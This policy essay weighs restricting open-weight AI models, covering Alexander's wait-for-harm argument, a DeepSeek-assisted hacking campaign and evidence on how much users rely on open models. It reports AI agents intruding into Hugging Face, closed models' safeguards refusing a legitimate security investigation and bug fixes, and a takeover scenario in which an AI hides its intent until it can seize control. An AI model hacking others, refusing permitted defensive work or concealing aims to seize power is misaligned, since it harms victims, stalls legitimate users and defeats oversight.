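The government also has little information about who uses these models. House investigators cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Without better data, the government would find it hard to predict who would oppose a restriction, or how strongly.

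Users of open models probably did not cause the monitoring policy to lapse, since Trump revoked the whole order and objected to AI regulation in general. But a plan to wait for evidence works only if later governments keep collecting it and stay willing to act on it, and in this case the next president abandoned much of the plan within months.

### Alexander's argument for waiting for a first harm

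Alexander would wait longest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he wrote as a member of the AI safety community who is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will be sustainable in the long run. He argued that people hate to make sacrifices while a disaster is approaching but react strongly, perhaps excessively, once it has begun. He cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid, and the incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If he is right, campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where acting after the first harm would be too late.

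Alexander thought a takeover by superintelligent AI met that condition. A system that intended to seize control would hide its intentions until it was ready to succeed, so there might be no small first attempt to learn from. Learning how to make AI safe could also take years. Although this is the exception in his argument, he did not think it required early limits on open weights. Nobody yet knows how to make closed models reliably safe either, and if companies did learn how, their models would be about six months ahead of the best open ones and could help people prepare. Raschka more recently estimated the lead at 93 days, about half as long.

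He argued that criminal hacking does not meet the condition because it happens all the time and its harm would grow gradually. Open-weight models might contribute to billions of dollars of damage, and people would then panic and ban them. He thought a collapse of the internet was implausible because governments would act long before that.

Biological terrorism worried him more. But most people who have attempted it have been bad at it, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would also make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and he expected even that to make the government "go into panic mode and ban everything".

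Finally, he argued that supporters of open weights are strong and convinced that they are right, so fighting them in advance "would burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". He recommended stating an honest prediction, taking no action against open weights, and saving influence for problems that cannot wait. He would still back good policies that happened to harm open weights, as long as the policies' supporters admitted the harm.

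Alexander agrees with defenders of the dependence argument that people who benefit from open models can block a restriction. He draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks an early attempt would almost certainly fail and a later one, after an incident, would almost certainly succeed. In the two-period example, he would set s close to zero and q close to one. Defenders have to show either that an early attempt has a reasonable chance or that an incident would not be enough for a later attempt to succeed.

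### If progress outruns the warning

Alexander conceded what he considered the strongest counterargument. Biological terrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack during the period when AI makes attacks somewhat more effective but not yet a thousand times more effective. The first AI-assisted attack could then be catastrophic.

A rough calculation shows what this risk depends on. Going from twice the effectiveness to a thousand times is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every month, the period in which a small attack could serve as a warning lasts nine months, and if it doubles every four months, the period lasts three years. Suppose attempts occur at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, over a period of *T* years. The chance of at least one attempt is then

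1 − e^(−aT)

The table uses invented rates of one and three attempts every two years. Its last column counts only attempts that leave the government at least six months to respond before the period ends.

| Time for effectiveness to double | Attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of one with six months left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.5 | 31% | 12% |
| One month | 1.5 | 68% | 31% |
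| Four months | 0.5 | 78% | 71% |
| Four months | 1.5 | 99% | 98% |

Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. More frequent attacks would make a useful warning much more likely, as the difference between 0.5 and 1.5 attempts a year shows. But if progress is fast, a useful warning remains unlikely even at the higher rate, because the government needs time to act. The calculation also optimistically assumes that investigators would discover that the attacker had used AI.

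He added that hacking alone would get people's attention before biology became dangerous. This would work only if governments responded with a rule that covered dangerous biological capabilities as well as hacking. Amodei worried that a capable model might let people weaponise a virus quickly while defences took years to build, so a missed warning in biology could be especially harmful.

### How large the incident would have to be

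Even if a warning comes in time, it has to be large enough to change policy. Two of Alexander's examples, the September 11 attacks and Covid, were full-scale disasters that followed smaller incidents. A bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people in 1993, and the SARS virus spread to many countries in 2003, but neither led to a response as large as the one after the later disaster. These cases support his claim that governments react strongly after a catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence that governments react strongly to the smaller incidents that come before one.

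The Hugging Face incident was a foreshock in his sense, but it fits his theory less well than it may have seemed to in August. In mid-September Trump told a technology summit that fears about AI were "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Later that month, Trump and his officials were still using the fear of Chinese dominance to argue for fewer rules, according to Johnson (2026), *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*. OpenAI's models are closed, so businesses that depend on open weights had no particular reason to resist a response to the incident. The administration still did not impose binding rules, which suggests that a warning incident can fail to produce a restriction even when users who depend on open weights don't oppose one.

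The public may have reacted more than the president did. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters gave heavy weight to AI and data centres. But the poll combined the two, which people oppose for quite different reasons. The new Congress meets in January, so a stronger response may yet come, though congressional leaders had not settled on a plan.

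If reliance on open-weight models increases, it will probably take a larger incident to produce a restriction, because there will be more opposition to overcome. An attack that would have been enough in 2026 might not be enough in 2029. Alexander's position therefore gets weaker the later the first serious harm occurs, unless the incident also reduces the opposition. That could happen if companies that host or sell the model feared lawsuits, or if their customers stopped wanting it. But an incident could also increase demand for open models among people defending against attacks.

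### The attacks with a DeepSeek model

A possible warning incident involving an open-weight model took place in October 2026. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported on 29 October that a hacking group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China had used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX with a DeepSeek model. The group attacked "more than 200 distinct organizations worldwide" in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to passages quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies.

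CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers had been active inside the systems of nine organisations. The company gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140 compromised targets, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had succeeded.

It is unclear how much the attacks depended on open weights. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger in scale, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The group may have saved money by running models on its own systems, which open weights make possible. But iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that the tool also works with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI,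 and that the group used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Without DeepSeek, the group might have switched to another model at higher cost or with more risk of detection.

No American restriction on publishing, hosting or using open-weight models appears to have followed CrowdStrike's report by early December. The ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies became public on 19 October but dates from late July, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), so it can't have been a response to the report. China's draft export controls also came before the report. The House investigation that ended in November with a call for bans had begun in April.

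The clearest response was a warning about ARTEX that the FBI issued in mid-November. It said that DeepSeek's models were the most common choice on attackers' own machines, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Trump's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but it announced no new rules. That day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed a Chinese model for a cyberattack on French supermarkets, without offering evidence, and predicted "a big incident somewhere in the world". Six days later Reuters reported that his department was discussing the disclosure plan for companies that use Chinese models.

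This is only weak evidence against Alexander. Little more than a month had passed, and espionage against ministries and companies is much less visible to the public than deaths or empty shops. He also expected billions of dollars in damage before a ban. But the case suggests that attacks on more than 200 organisations, including defence companies, are not enough to produce a quick restriction. Unless his supporters specify how large an incident has to be, they can dismiss any incident that draws no response as too small, which makes the theory impossible to test.

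Neither the disclosure plan nor a ban on Chinese models in federal systems would have affected a foreign hacking group. An incident that serves as a warning may therefore lead to measures against reliance on Chinese suppliers but leave developers free to publish the next model.

Waiting can also allow a tool to spread before anyone tries to withdraw it. ARTEX's creator removed the tool from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then users had made more than 12,000 copies of the project. Vapor Panda began using it nine days after the removal.

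## The case that users' reliance is a reason to keep models open

Defenders of open-weight models argue that if a restriction would seriously harm the hospitals, banks or ministries that rely on these models, that harm counts against the restriction, and the people harmed are entitled to resist. They add that restricting open models would make users more dependent on the few companies that sell closed models, and on any government that can order those companies to cut off their customers.

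### When opposition is a sign that a rule costs too much

People who campaign against a restriction may be right, though those who make the dependence argument count a successful campaign as a failure of policy. Suppose a rule would prevent 10 units of harm a year but cause users 30. A legislature that dropped the rule after hearing from those users would have made the correct decision, and it might not have learned about the harm to them any other way. Opposition is a problem only when it defeats a restriction that would do more good than harm.

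The policy writer Ben Brooks proposed a standard of this kind in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Governments would judge whether a risk is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against benefits and considering how certain the estimates are. By this standard, growing reliance makes a restriction harder to justify because people have more to lose from it.

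But reliance is an imperfect measure of value. A firm that would have to spend $2 million to move to an equally good closed model has a reason to fight a ban, even if openness gives it no lasting advantage. The firm wants to avoid the cost of moving, and a government could cover that cost or allow several years for the change.

### The open letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia and many other companies also signed, makes four main arguments for open models, based on access, competition, customer control and security.

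The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying the highest prices for every task. They recommend keeping the most capable models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* supports this advice, claiming that a smaller model fine-tuned on an organisation's own data does that organisation's work better than a general one. If so, most of the benefit comes from models well behind the frontier, and restricting only models above a high capability threshold would preserve most of it.

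The argument from competition applies less well to older models. Open weights create rivalry among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of American businesses' use of AI models through paid interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and the figure presumably excludes firms that run models themselves. Still, if the market is anywhere near that concentrated, an open model has to be fairly close to the best closed ones to push down their prices.

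Control matters to customers partly because a downloaded model stays the same until they change it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* gives the example of a company that has tested a model on hundreds of its own cases. If the model is closed and the provider updates it, the company may have to repeat those tests. Customers who run a model themselves also keep the records of its use. In January 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, an American judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. The order was possible because the conversations were on OpenAI's servers.

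However, few customers can have this control over the largest models. Kimi K3 needs well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed, so many firms would have to rent machines or pay a host to run it. They could still switch hosts and keep the same model.

On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. They compare this with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The Centre for Future Generations objects that open weights let users remove a model's safeguards, whereas community review generally makes open-source software safer. Amodei also doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

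The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still reject prohibition and ask for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Their warning against "premature restrictions" leaves room for later ones, so someone who holds the "safe now, dangerous later" position could have signed the letter. But they do not say what evidence would show that a restriction was no longer premature. Their preference for demonstrated harms is also hard to reconcile with their concession, because a rule adopted after a harm would come too late to control the model that caused it.

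### Protection against being cut off

Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of companies and cannot inspect or adapt them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a few dominant companies might capture their regulators and obtain policies that keep out new competitors. It also notes that a model on a local machine keeps working when a cloud service or internet connection fails, which matters for uses such as rescue drones.

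Governments can cut off closed models too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic believed it had to disable both models for everyone, though its less powerful models remained available.

The shutdown was brief, but it alarmed other governments. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on a few AI models and drew a parallel with the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). A European Commission spokesman considered the shutdown another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). In July, the Commission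 acknowledged that the most advanced capabilities come mainly from outside the EU and that decisions about who gets them are often opaque (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

A ministry that had downloaded an open-weight model in May would have lost nothing in June. Many governments already build on such models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they build their models, 23 start from an existing open-weight model for at least some of their work.

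The June order also shows the power a government gives up when a model is open. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the order followed reports that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. Whether or not the order was wise, it took the model out of use, which no order could have done if Anthropic had published the weights. Because published weights cannot be recalled, users of an open model are safe from a cut-off, but the public also cannot get rid of the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

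Open weights also secure access only to the versions that people already have. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told the Science Media Center that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing weights, according to The Decoder. Brooks accepts that companies may release them only for a time. Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, the Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans who adopt them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute would instead secure access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

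European businesses seem less worried than their governments. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, the researcher Francesca Musiani said that most of them still put productivity and performance ahead of full control over their AI or data. So fear of being cut off may motivate governments to defend open models more than it motivates private firms.

### Hugging Face's investigation

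In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by models that OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged were its own. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually have taken, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials it referred to left the company.

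Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the Indian Express noted that several security researchers had also found closed models too restrictive for defensive work. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) cautioned that this was one user's report, not a recognised test.

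The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence against restrictions in general. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 about a month before the investigation, so a ban on publishing more dangerous models would not have stopped Hugging Face from using it. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have. The case is therefore a much stronger objection to a rule based on country of origin than to one based on capability.

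Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators a version with fewer safeguards. But an organisation would have to apply before an attack and would still have to send sensitive records to the developer. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready in advance, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

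Defenders will presumably need better models as attackers improve, so they have reason to want new releases as well as old ones. But new releases help attackers too. GLM-5.3, which produced the Firefox attacks, is the next version of the model Hugging Face had used.

### Early restrictions also create defenders

An early restriction could be as hard to lift as a late one would be to impose, because the closed-model companies it shielded from competition could resist its removal. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, developed this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), in reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. He argued that such rules would leave full access to the best models with a few companies, which could use those models to build better ones faster than anyone else. As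 the companies pulled ahead, they would have more money and influence to capture the licensing board. He feared that the effects might be "impossible to undo".

There is some evidence that leading AI companies stand to gain from restrictions on open models. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei granted that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this was his aim. Brooks reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls on frontier models. In July 2026 Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter in defence of open weights, which does not fit the accusation well. But companies can come to defend a rule they never requested once they profit from it.

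Howard also compares bad regulation to leaded petrol, which took decades to phase out because it was profitable. The comparison better supports his opponents, because leaded petrol was a harmful product that legislators were slow to act against while its makers earned large profits. Defenders of the dependence argument expect something similar to happen with open models.

The two risks also differ in how easily they can be reversed, which favours early restriction. Developers could publish their weights the day after a government repealed a ban, but a government that imposes a ban late cannot retrieve weights that are already public. Repeal would also have powerful supporters, since chipmakers and cloud companies stand to gain from open models. Howard may therefore be too pessimistic about whether a government could lift an early restriction.

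If he is right, his objection changes the two-period example in two ways. First, the government never lifts an unnecessary restriction, which lowers the critical chance of later success from 62 to 44 per cent. Second, Howard expects concentrated power to do harm of its own, which the example leaves out. Call that harm *C*, so that an early restriction is worth −*C*. Waiting is worth

10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500 = −22

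even if a later restriction is certain to fail. If *C* is more than 22, waiting is better however poor the prospects of acting later. That is only slightly more than the 20 units that safe open models would provide in the second period, so a moderate fear of concentrated power is enough to reverse the conclusion.

Howard's advice not to hurry also assumed that governments had time to learn before they must decide. He cited a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. If AI advances much faster than that, governments will have less time to learn.

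### Costs that users do not bear

A firm that saves money with an open-weight model does not bear the hospital's losses when a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital. The amount the firm would spend to keep the model, or to lobby for it, therefore doesn't include those losses. The victims may live in another country and have no say in whether the model stays open. Users are entitled to a hearing, and perhaps to compensation, but the harm to others is a good reason not to give them a veto.

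Defenders of open models can fairly reply that non-users also benefit when these models improve security, and would also suffer if a few companies held too much power. Closed models can also harm people who never chose to use them, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed. The relevant comparison is between the harm that open release adds and the harm that a restriction would add. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) doubt that open weights deliver as much democratisation, innovation and accountability as their advocates claim. If they are right, a restriction would do less harm than those advocates suggest.

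Even very large benefits from today's models would not justify every later release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users get 20 units of benefit from an existing model and would get 23 from its successor. Blocking the successor deprives them of only 3 units, since they keep the old model. The government should therefore block the successor if publishing it would add more than 3 units of expected harm, and allow it if it would add less. Users lose more from a block if competitors abroad keep improving, so a justified restriction might need review every year or so.

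*Beyond the Binary* (2026) follows similar reasoning. It proposes deciding how open each model should be by rigorously assessing its risks, with safety "demonstrated" before release. Brooks would accept some of this. If necessary, he would require developers of frontier models to obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and release models only after a documented decision. But he would allow release unless there was good evidence of unacceptable risk, whereas *Beyond the Binary* would require developers to show that release is safe. When the evidence is thin, as it often is for a new and more capable model, Brooks's rule would permit release and the paper's would prevent it.

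## How much businesses, researchers and governments rely on open models

Supporters and opponents of restriction both tend to assume that many people rely on open-weight models, but most of the figures they cite measure use rather than reliance. Reliance is harder to measure because it concerns what users would lose if they had to stop, and hardly anyone has had to. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that studies of these models' economic impact are limited, and uses estimates for open science and open-source software instead. The available evidence comes from downloads, traffic through routing services, spending and surveys, any of which can overstate or understate reliance.

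### Downloads and derivatives

The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, an appeal for more American open models, used Hugging Face download counts for six large developers. By August 2025, the leading American and Chinese models each had around 300 million downloads, and European ones had about 100 million. The number of users is unknown, because an automated test may download the same files every night, while a hosting company can download them once and serve thousands of customers.

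Derivatives, the fine-tuned versions that users publish, are better evidence of investment because making them takes work. According to the ATOM Project, the share of new derivatives built on Meta's Llama fell from nearly 50 per cent in autumn 2024 to 15 per cent in summer 2025, while the share built on Qwen rose above 40 per cent. Either developers left Llama without much trouble, or newcomers chose Qwen while Llama's users stayed. Both families are open, so the shift doesn't show how hard it would be to leave open models altogether.

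### A third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue

Open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue, according to the most widely quoted figures. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published these figures in 2026 in its first *State of Open Source AI* report. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), called the gap between use and revenue "the prize" in the fight over open models.

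The two figures seem to come from different studies. The 4 per cent figure comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which examined traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. On average, open models processed 20.67 per cent of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and earned 4.18 per cent of the revenue. The one-third figure matches *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which found that open models had reached about that share by late 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for 20 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue, which are both consistent with Nagle and Yue.

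Open models can have a much larger share of tokens than of revenue because they are cheap. If *s* is their share of tokens and *p* is their average price as a fraction of the average closed price, then

revenue share = sp / (sp + 1 − s)

Nagle and Yue found that open models cost 15.66 per cent as much as closed ones. At that price, the formula gives 3.9 per cent when *s* is 0.2067, which is close to the share they observed, and 7.3 per cent when *s* is one third. The popular pair of figures therefore exaggerates the contrast for 2025.

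It was about right a year later for Vercel, a cloud company that also routes requests to AI models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported that in June open-weight models processed 29 per cent of its tokens but accounted for less than 4 per cent of spending. That means they cost at most about a tenth as much per token as closed models.

Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices mainly to competition among hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. When any company can host a model, customers pay for little more than the computing. One would therefore expect open models to earn a small share of revenue even if people depended on them heavily, so that small share is poor evidence that users could do without them.

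Open models' share of use has also grown quickly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that open weights' share of Vercel's tokens rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to a record 62 per cent on 22 August. On OpenRouter, the share of traffic handled by closed models from the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23 per cent by July, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But total use of these closed models was still rising, so much of the growth in open models probably came from new work rather than from firms moving existing products off closed ones.

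Spending has shifted towards open models less than token use has. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) puts open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter at about 15 per cent, roughly a third of their share of tokens. Token counts also weight long jobs more heavily. Business Standard (2026) noted that open models led OpenRouter in tokens but not in the number of requests.

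This evidence covers a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handled about 1 per cent of world spending on running AI models in 2025, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing to use open models, since "the point is to be able to swap between models". Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably among the users least dependent on any one model. The most dependent users, such as a hospital running a fine-tuned model on its own servers, are mostly missing from the data.

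### What users would pay if open models disappeared

Nagle and Yue also made an estimate that comes closer to measuring dependence. They calculated what OpenRouter's users would have paid if open models had not existed and each user had moved to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well on standard tests. Spending would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5 per cent of the platform's revenue. Scaled up to the whole market, estimated at $35.1 billion, that is $350 million to $1.23 billion a year.

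Users of open models accounted for only 4.18 per cent of the revenue, so the same increase would have raised their bills by roughly 24 to 84 per cent. Few of these businesses would have been in serious financial trouble, because closed developers also sell small, cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

The estimate leaves out most of what would make users dependent on open models. It assumes that a test score captures everything a customer needs and that switching models is free, and it excludes fine-tuned models and anything that runs locally. It also describes the summer of 2025, when open models had a much smaller share of tokens. It is reasonable evidence that the typical customer of a hosted open model had a tolerable alternative, but it doesn't show whether other users did.

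### Surveys of developers and companies

In a May 2026 survey that the research firm SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79 per cent of developers who were adding AI to their applications said they used open models, and 71 per cent said they used closed ones. But only 51 per cent of those using open models ran them in production (in a working product or service), compared with 63 per cent of those using closed models. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 40 per cent of the developers had an open model in production and 45 per cent had a closed one.

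The difference is larger at big companies. The production rate for closed models rises from 54 per cent at small businesses to 73 per cent at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rises only from 53 to 57 per cent. Most complaints from developers using open models were about deploying, scaling and maintaining them. If legislators are most likely to hear objections from large firms, those firms' lean towards closed models matters for how much opposition restrictions on open models would face.

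Surveys that ask whether a company uses open models produce high numbers because one team's experiment is enough for a yes. In McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, 63 per cent of respondents said that their organisation used an open source AI model, often alongside closed ones. By contrast, Constellation Research reported that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June 2026. The figures cover different groups of companies, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the measured rate of use depends on what counts as use. Neither figure shows what a company would do if its open model became unavailable.

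### What a firm would have to redo

Suppose an insurance company has fine-tuned a Qwen model to summarise claims and runs it on its own servers. To replace the model, the company would have to do most of the following work.

| Part of the work | Moving to another open-weight model | Moving to a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions that staff had tuned to the old model's habits | The same |
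| Fine-tuning | Train the new model on the same examples | Train it through the developer's service, if the developer offers this, or do without |
| Evaluation | Rerun the old tests and look for new kinds of error | The same, and again whenever the developer changes the model |
| Hosting | Adjust the software and perhaps buy more memory | Connect to the developer's service and find another use for the servers |
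| Compliance | Check the new licence and the model's origin | Check the contract, where the data will go and who can read them |

The company can reuse its training examples and tests, which may have been the most expensive things to assemble, but it can't use the fine-tuned weights in a different model. Most of the table doesn't apply to a firm that uses a hosted model and never fine-tuned it. That firm may need only a few days to adjust its prompts and check the results.

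No study seems to have measured what it costs to move from open models to closed ones, but there is indirect evidence from firms that stay with closed models. In the summer of 2025, a large Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. After controlling for price and test scores in various ways, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than comparable closed ones.

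Switching costs may be one reason firms stay on closed models when a better open model is available at a tenth of the price, particularly if their teams have spent months adjusting prompts to one model. If so, switching costs could also keep firms on open models. But Nagle and Yue could not separate them from other explanations, some of which would make a move to a closed model easier. For example, a manager who prefers OpenAI because nobody will blame him for choosing it, or because there is a large company to sue, would have little reason to resist going back to it.

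*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that even on OpenRouter, where changing models is simple, only 35.8 per cent of applications used at least two models in the latest month studied, so most had no alternative already running. Krikorian advises developers who rely on a closed service to keep an open model ready for production so that they can switch easily. A restriction on open models would do much less harm to a firm that relied on one but kept a closed model ready.

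For heavy users who have to switch from open to closed models, the higher price afterwards may matter more than the cost of switching. Nagle and Yue's average prices were $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. At those prices, a firm that processes 10 billion tokens a month would pay $2,300 a month with an open model and $18,600 with a closed one, a difference of about $196,000 a year. If switching cost $60,000 (an invented figure), the extra running cost would exceed that within four months. A long transition period would reduce the switching cost but only postpone the extra running cost. A cheap closed model might be good enough, in which case the difference would be much smaller.

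### Uses without a closed substitute

Some users would not accept a closed service at any price. They include hospitals with confidential records and operators of machines without an internet connection, such as those on a ship or in a secure laboratory. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical workloads, although a closed service with servers inside the country might satisfy some of those rules. Other customers need to keep one version of a model unchanged for years because their product was approved with it, or need to alter the model more deeply than a developer's service permits.

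The developer of a closed model could install it on a customer's premises under contract, but would have to trust the customer not to copy the weights. A bank or a defence ministry is therefore more likely to get such terms than a small clinic.

Mistaken beliefs about data security can also discourage organisations from using open models. Nagle and Yue met organisations that thought an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept queries to a Chinese model even when it ran on the organisation's own machines. As these misunderstandings fade, more firms with sensitive data may adopt open models, and some of them will then find it hard to stop using them.

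But many of these uses do not require an especially capable model. A system that turns a doctor's dictation into notes and passes the hospital's tests today will probably still pass them in three years. Its owner depends on open weights but can manage without the next release.

### Research that needs the weights

Some research is impossible through a closed service. To learn how a model represents a fact, a researcher has to read the numbers inside it while it runs, but a closed service returns only the model's answer. Researchers also can't use a closed service to test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, or to develop a new training method. They can use one to ask a model thousands of questions and check its answers for political bias, but nobody can repeat the experiment after the developer retires the model.

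The ATOM Project gives an example of how concentrated this reliance can be. One of the most active areas of AI research in 2025 was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a model's answer is correct and the model learns from the result. Researchers did most of this work on Qwen because it was strong at mathematics and coding. They could have used other open models with some loss of quality, but could have used a closed model only if its developer gave them the same access to training.

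*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies the wider community of people who run models themselves. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum whose members include hobbyists and professionals. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics and kept 23. They then analysed by hand 134 heavily discussed posts from these topics and 2,270 comments, with one researcher assigning themes and the others questioning those choices.

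Members said they used open models because they wanted privacy, the freedom to experiment, an escape from what they saw as censorship, and a model that would not change without warning. The main deterrents were the difficulty of learning confusing tools and the better performance of closed models, for instance in languages other than English. Some members insisted that a model is open only if its developer also publishes the training data and code, but others were content with anything they could run and adapt.

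Lee and colleagues also found that forum members relied heavily on things they had built together, such as datasets, tests and programs for running models. These outlast any one model. An earlier study that they cite described users of open models as nomadic, moving to each new model as it beats the last. So members probably depend much less on a particular model than on a steady supply of models that work with their tools. The study can't show how common these attitudes are, since people join such a forum because they already like running models themselves. The period it covers also ends just as DeepSeek's R1 model was bringing in a much larger audience.

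### Governments that build on other countries' models

American companies supply nearly two-thirds of the base models that national programmes train further for their own purposes, according to the index of government-backed AI projects described by consensusdrift. Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 base models that governments have disclosed, and Qwen for five.

The United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a model for multi-step reasoning, in September 2025. The university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a few months after the country announced Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American partners. Chile's Latam-GPT and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM use Llama. Singapore's SEA-LION, which dates from late 2023, was the only project in the index to use Qwen before 2025.

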